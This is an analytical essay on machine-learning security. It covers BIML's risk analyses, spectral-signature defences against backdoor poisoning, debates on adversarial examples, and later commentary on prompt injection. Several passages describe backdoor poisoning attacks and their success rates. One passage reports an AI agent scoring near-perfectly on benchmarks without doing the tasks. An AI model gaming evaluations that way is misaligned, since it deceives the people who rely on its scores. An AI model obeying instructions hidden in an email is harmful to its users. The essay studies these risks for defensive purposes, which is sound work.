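In one run, 500 poisoned pictures made the network misclassify 92% of marked test pictures. The method removed all 500, and the new network misclassified none. In a harder case, 57 of 250 poisoned pictures remained, but the misclassification rate still fell from 74.2% to 2%.

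The same calculation failed on the raw pixels. The poisoned pictures stood out only in the learned representation, because the network had learned to amplify the mark as a strong clue to the label. This supports the claim that representation matters for security, since the same filter worked on one representation and failed on the other. It also makes model-independent checks less plausible, because the useful representation came from a model that the attacker had already poisoned.

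Spectral signatures did not work against every attack. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned pictures whose representations lie close to those of clean ones. In most of its tests, spectral signatures found none of the 100 poisoned pictures among 800, even though the defender knew which class to search. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) notes more generally that such filters assume poisoned examples lie far from clean ones, and that a capable attacker can keep them close. Researchers are still refining the method. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code, where poisoning 1% of the data was enough for every attack in the study to succeed completely.

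### Whether the extra information is useless

The case for transforming inputs assumes that attackers exploit information irrelevant to the task. Two months before the article, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) published *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, which explains adversarial examples differently. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still correlates with it after an attacker makes the most damaging small change allowed. They argue that many features are useful but not robust. Models learn these features, which people cannot see, because they improve accuracy.

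To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures very slightly so that a standard model assigned them to another class, then relabelled them with that class. A picture labelled "cat" might still look like a dog. They trained new models only on these pictures and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.3% when the new classes were chosen at random and 43.7% when they depended systematically on the old ones. Normal training gives 95.3%, and guessing would give 10%. The tiny alterations must therefore have carried real information about the classes.

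This resembles the article's account of entanglement, though it has different consequences for design. A perfect filter can remove irrelevant variation without lowering accuracy, but removing useful variation lowers it, just as dropping the weak direction in the deblurring example lost a real signal.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, restore some support for the article's view. They trained models on the non-robust features using four learning methods, including some that need no labels. With the least successful method, accuracy was only 31% of that achieved with the original pictures, compared with 79% for the robust features. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a particular way of learning. A system that learns differently might then lose little accuracy from a filter, but an ordinary classifier would still lose some.

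The closest recent parallel to entanglement is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small artificial models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, as the representation hypothesis would predict. In a real image classifier, they showed only the reverse, that adversarial training changes superposition, so we don't yet know whether engineers could make a full-sized model safer by reducing the overlap directly.

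### A hypothesis without a measure

The article reports no experiments on representation and doesn't define a measure of how good a representation is. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute. When thermometer encoding fails, a supporter can say it was the wrong representation, and can call any encoding that succeeds the right one. To make the hypothesis testable, supporters would have to specify a property in advance, such as low condition numbers or little superposition, and predict that models that have it to a greater degree resist attack better, other things being equal.

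The 2020 report does not supply a measure either. Instead, McGraw and colleagues turn the hypothesis into several separate risks for engineers to check:

- **Input encoding:** many image formats discard information when they compress a picture, and engineers should find out how this affects the model.
- **Weak representation in a data set:** a model that sorts texts by topic, trained mostly on English with a little Spanish, will put all the Spanish texts in one group.
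- **Entangled data:** a classifier meant to tell huskies from wolves turned out to be detecting snow.
- **Representation fluidity:** a model needs some fluidity to generalise, but too much is a risk.

McGraw and colleagues recommend robust representations as a remedy for blind spots in learning algorithms. Their example is word2vec, which encodes words with similar meanings as similar numbers.

These risks are easier to act on than the hypothesis, and considering them also guards against careless use of it. Engineers who transform inputs to remove noise are told to consider what the transformation discards, and that normalising data can destroy a feature the model needs. In 2019, entanglement meant noise mixed with useful information inside a model, but the 2020 entry also covers an outside data source that changes its encoding without warning. An engineer can check for such a change by comparing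 new data with old, but the report gives no similar test for when a model's representation has become too fluid.

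## The 2020 risk analysis and the reception of the work

Within about five months, BIML finished the risk analysis announced in the article. "An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems" is dated 13 January 2020 and has two parts, a catalogue of 78 risks and a discussion of ten design principles. In it, McGraw and colleagues cite the 2019 article only once, for the danger that a published model may contain hidden behaviour, and get its title slightly wrong.

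### Nine components and 78 risks

Because ML systems differ, McGraw and colleagues analysed a generic one and left engineers to adapt the results. They divided it into nine components, listed roughly in the order developers build and run a system. The bank's loan model from the earlier examples would fit these components as follows.

| Component | In the loan system | One of the listed risks |
|---|---|---|
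| Raw data | Records of past borrowers | The records do not represent the people who will apply. |
| Dataset assembly | Cleaning the records and turning them into numbers | Conversion to a simpler text format strips the accents from Spanish words. |
| Datasets | Training, validation and test sets | The test set leaves out some kinds of case. |
| Learning algorithm | The method that adjusts the parameters | An insider quietly changes the training settings. |
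| Evaluation | Tests before release | The team picks test data that make the model look good. |
| Inputs | New applications | Applicants control the information that the model receives. |
| Model | The trained parameters | The bank reuses a published model for a purpose its makers never intended. |
| Inference algorithm | Software that runs the model on each application | An attacker changes its settings after the tests are over. |
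| Outputs | Decisions and scores | Nobody can explain the decisions, so nobody notices when they go wrong. |

McGraw and colleagues add ten system-wide risks that arise between components or across several. One is error propagation, in which other software treats a model's guess as fact. Evtimov and colleagues found flaws of this kind in deployed systems.

The total of 78 risks is one too low. The nine components have 69 entries and there are ten system-wide risks, which makes 79. The miscount is probably because two different risks, one about settings and one about confidence scores, share the label "inference:3". Several cross-references also give the wrong number, which makes the catalogue harder to use.

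The 2020 risk analysis includes suggested controls for eight of the components. For example, a bank whose model keeps learning could periodically restore it to a known state, which limits the time an attacker has to steer it. There are no controls for outputs or for the system-wide risks, and none specifically for adversarial examples. McGraw defended the emphasis on identifying risks in Dark Reading's *Architectural Analysis IDs 78 Specific Risks in Machine-Learning Systems*, saying that identifying them is "more than half the battle" because engineers can then design around them. That may be true of text encoding, but it is much less convincing for adversarial examples, which researchers had identified years earlier and still could not reliably stop.

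### The top ten and the six kinds of attack

In the 2020 report, McGraw and colleagues map the same six categories of attack onto their diagram of the generic system, marking where each manipulation attack strikes and where each extraction attack draws information out. They distinguish attacks from risks because one attack may exploit several risks together. For example, a fraud ring that copies the loan model and tests applications on the copy exploits at least three risks: outsiders can learn the model by querying it, confidence scores help them adjust their attempts, and applicants control the input.

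McGraw and colleagues also picked out ten risks as the most important. Only the first six have a plausible place in the taxonomy.

| Rank | Risk | Closest category of attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adversarial examples | Input manipulation |
| 2 | Data poisoning | Training-data manipulation |
| 3 | Manipulation of a system that keeps learning | Training-data manipulation |
| 4 | Transfer learning attack | Model manipulation |
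| 5 | Data confidentiality | Training-data extraction |
| 6 | Data trustworthiness | Training-data or input manipulation, if someone tampers with the data |
| 7 | Reproducibility | None |
| 8 | Overfitting | None |
| 9 | Encoding integrity | None |
| 10 | Output integrity | None |

Problems with reproducibility, overfitting and encoding integrity can cause trouble without any attacker. If nobody can reproduce a team's results, the team may trust a model that works less well than it seems. An overfitted model has memorised its training data, and attackers can find adversarial examples close to the training examples. As an example of an encoding problem, McGraw and colleagues imagine a classifier trained on high-resolution stock photographs of dogs and low-quality internet pictures of cats. If the developers include camera metadata, the model may learn to distinguish the two sources rather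 than the animals.

Output integrity does involve an attacker, who gets between the model and whatever receives its answers, but the taxonomy has no category for this attack. The attacker might, for example, change the loan model's "refuse" to "approve" before it reaches the bank's payment software.

Input extraction and model extraction are missing from the top ten. Model theft appears further down the catalogue as "steal the box". The entry closest to input extraction is a warning that users of a remote system may expose their input to its owners.

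McGraw and colleagues list adversarial examples first, even though they think these receive disproportionate attention. They describe the list as what they believe to be the top ten risks and give no scores for likelihood or damage, so it doesn't help the bank much with its earlier question of how to spend a limited budget.

### Ten design principles

The second part of the report goes through ten principles, including least privilege, defence in depth, failing securely and reluctance to trust. They come from Saltzer and Schroeder by way of McGraw and Viega's *Building Secure Software*. Papernot had used the same source, and McGraw and colleagues say their treatment is closer to engineering than to operations.

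The difference is smaller than they suggest. Like Papernot, they recommend cutting off a system's access to its training data after training and logging users' queries. They would also use the log to block combinations of queries that reveal sensitive data.

McGraw and colleagues give more distinctive advice on dividing up a system. Engineers often organise ML work as a pipeline of stages, but the paper warns that the borders between stages are usually poor security barriers, and that many teams put everything into one software container with no internal barriers at all. McGraw and colleagues also admit that their principles conflict. Defence in depth means adding controls, while simplicity means keeping the system small, so how many controls to add depends on the particular system.

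### Citations of the article

BIML's website calls the 2019 article "An introduction to BIML", which fairly describes how others have used it. Surveys cite it for its general position. Xiong and colleagues, at the National Research Council Canada, cite it with another work for the view that engineers should consider ML risks at the design level. They turn this view into a process that starts with understanding the weaknesses of ML techniques, followed by a threat model, a search for vulnerabilities, countermeasures and systematic evaluation. However, they classify attacks by the three dimensions of Barreno and colleagues rather than BIML's six categories.

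Chen and Babar (2022), in *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems*, cite the article when they call for research on secure development throughout a system's life. They also supply some of the evidence the article lacked. Of the 52 papers on security threats in their survey, 30 dealt with attacks on models, 15 with attacks on data and only seven with attacks on the wider system. They compared twelve earlier reviews and judged that none covered secure development practices. Their search terms, such as "attack" and "vulnerability", would tend to turn up attack papers, but the shortage of system-level work among those papers is still striking.

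The taxonomy may have influenced *Winning the Battle for Secure ML* (Maaroof, 2025), an open textbook that lists the same six categories under almost the same names. It adds a seventh, "environmental attacks", for attacks on the computers that host the algorithms and data, which BIML had deliberately left out. Maaroof credits the text to Maikel Mardjan and Asim Jahan and does not mention BIML, so the resemblance suggests a link but does not prove one.

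Open Philanthropy, a US grant-making organisation, recommended a $150,000 grant to BIML for research led by McGraw. The grant's three aims match the article's three lines of work. Open Philanthropy's team on potential risks from advanced AI hoped the research would advance the field of ML security.

### Reviews and uses of the 2020 report

The 2020 report attracted more detailed attention. Adam Shostack, a specialist in threat modelling, reviewed it in a *Threat Model Thursday* post on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He called it an important step but found the list of risks hard to use. He couldn't tell which problems belonged under "data confidentiality" and which under "storage". He also found that the list mixed actions an attacker could take with failures and the effects of failures, such as legal trouble. Some names puzzled him, such as "trustworthiness" for tampering with input data.

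He has a point about overlap, as the catalogue contains fewer than 78 distinct problems. Feedback loops appear separately as risks to raw data, inputs and outputs, and continued learning appears under datasets, the learning algorithm and inference. The repetition is still useful because the people who collect a bank's data may never speak to those who run its model, and each group needs the warning.

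Shostack also asked how BIML meant people to use the list, and whether it was picturing a series of meetings between senior engineers. He compared the list with STRIDE, a mnemonic for six kinds of threat that analysts use as a prompt, and concluded that BIML had produced "an analysis, rather than an analytic tool". He suspected that the list would suit specialists in ML security better than ordinary ML engineers or security staff, and pointed out that this was testable.

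Readers have found the structure confusing. Shostack counted the system-wide risks separately from the 78, although the risks add up to 78 only if those are included. He also had to correct his review because he had missed that the top ten came from the longer list. Dark Reading attributed all 78 risks to individual components. It also reported that BIML had sorted its risks into categories such as input manipulation and data manipulation, but those are categories of attacks.

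McGraw writes on the *Science* page of his website that the 2020 work has been used in IriusRisk's threat-modelling tool, at Google for internal analysis, and by the US Air Force in research grant solicitations. IriusRisk partly confirms the first use by listing BIML as one of two references for its library of ML threats. It also describes the library's purpose in nearly the same words that BIML had used for its report. The library attaches countermeasures to threats in a system diagram, much as Shostack had suggested when he wrote that the core of the analysis could become a tool. However, IriusRisk's choice of the work was not independent, because McGraw chaired the company's technical advisory board from 2020 to 2024. The evidence for the other two uses is McGraw's own statement.

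### Large language models and the closed part of the design

In January 2024 BIML published a second risk analysis, of large language models, to show how engineers could adapt the generic list to a particular kind of system. It contains 81 risks and a new top ten. In McGraw and Farrow, McGraw explains that four of the original nine components (dataset assembly, datasets, the learning algorithm and evaluation) are now inside a black box. The company that trained the model controls these four, and a bank that builds a product on the model sees only the other five. BIML places 23 of the 81 risks inside the black box.

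This is a problem for the 2019 argument that engineers should examine a design while they can still change it, because the bank's engineers can't examine decisions that another company has already made and keeps secret. BIML proposes regulation, and its report suggests how regulators might manage each of the 23 risks or at least make the hidden decisions visible. McGraw compares the idea to the list of ingredients on a can of food. Such a list would let the bank avoid a model trained on material it distrusts, but he concedes that it would not explain how the model works.

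BIML ranked what it calls recursive pollution first in the new list. It can happen without an attack, because people put models' confident-sounding errors on the internet and developers then collect them to train the next models. The 2020 analysis had included it among thirteen risks to raw data, but not in the top ten, and illustrated it with a rumour that Google Translate had once learned from its own translations.

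McGraw now argues on his website that a design-level risk can exist without an adversary, so he prefers the term "machine learning security" to "adversarial AI". He has a good case, because attackers can exploit a fault whoever caused it, and he and his coauthors had already argued in the 2020 report that no unreliable system can be secure. But a security team that accepts this broader definition of risk also becomes responsible for data quality, reproducibility and discrimination, and still needs a way to decide which risks to address first.

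Work on the hypothesis about representation had made less progress. McGraw told Farrow in March 2024 that the field badly needed a science of representation. He said BIML was working on ideas such as sparseness, but had nothing it was "willing to stand behind yet".

### The comparison with software in 1998

In "No Security Meter for AI", which BIML published in May 2026, McGraw and three colleagues compare AI security today to software security in 1998. The industry concentrated on buffer overflows and penetration testing then, and the four say that most security people now talk about prompt injection and red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. McGraw had told Farrow in 2024 that "You cannot pen test your way to security". In the 2026 paper, he and his colleagues extend this criticism to benchmarks, citing researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who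 showed that an AI agent could get near-perfect scores on eight prominent benchmarks without completing a single task.

*AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount* (Goldman, 2026) describes a meeting of standards groups near Washington where McGraw pointed out that benchmarks tend to test how well AI systems perform security tasks, which doesn't show how secure the systems themselves are. A model could be excellent at finding vulnerabilities in other people's software and still follow instructions hidden in an email. Security expert Bruce Schneier reprinted the paper's summary in *On AI Security* (2026) and called it a "Good report", but didn't discuss its argument.

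McGraw and his colleagues expect that AI security will "probably" be able to follow software security in measuring what organisations do. Their example is the Building Security In Maturity Model, which McGraw's former company Cigital first released in 2009 and which records the security practices of real firms. The ninth version drew on 120 firms. A firm can follow good practices and still release an insecure product, and McGraw and his colleagues accept that this approach would not provide a security meter either.

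The comparison with 1998 is more useful as a description of where people direct their attention than as a forecast, because the technical problems differ. A programmer could remove a buffer overflow by checking the length of the input, but developers have no comparably complete fix for prompt injection. Apostol Vassilev of NIST told the Washington meeting that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. He recommended that companies keep updating their guardrails, attacking their own systems and patching the flaws they find before others exploit them.

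That sounds a lot like penetrate and patch, the practice McGraw has opposed since 1997. But Vassilev also wants companies to limit the damage from successful attacks and recover quickly, and they have to design for that in advance. He told the meeting that AI security is not a problem "that can be solved once and done", which is hard to reconcile with McGraw's claim in 2024 that NIST believed a system could be declared secure once known attacks had failed against it.

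Engineers also have more security guidance than their predecessors did in the 1990s. McGraw recalls concluding at the time that the makers of the Java programming language had nowhere to learn how to avoid their security mistakes. By 2026, according to Goldman, organisations faced overlapping frameworks and competing recommendations, with little agreement on where to start. BIML's lists of 78 and 81 risks are part of this guidance.
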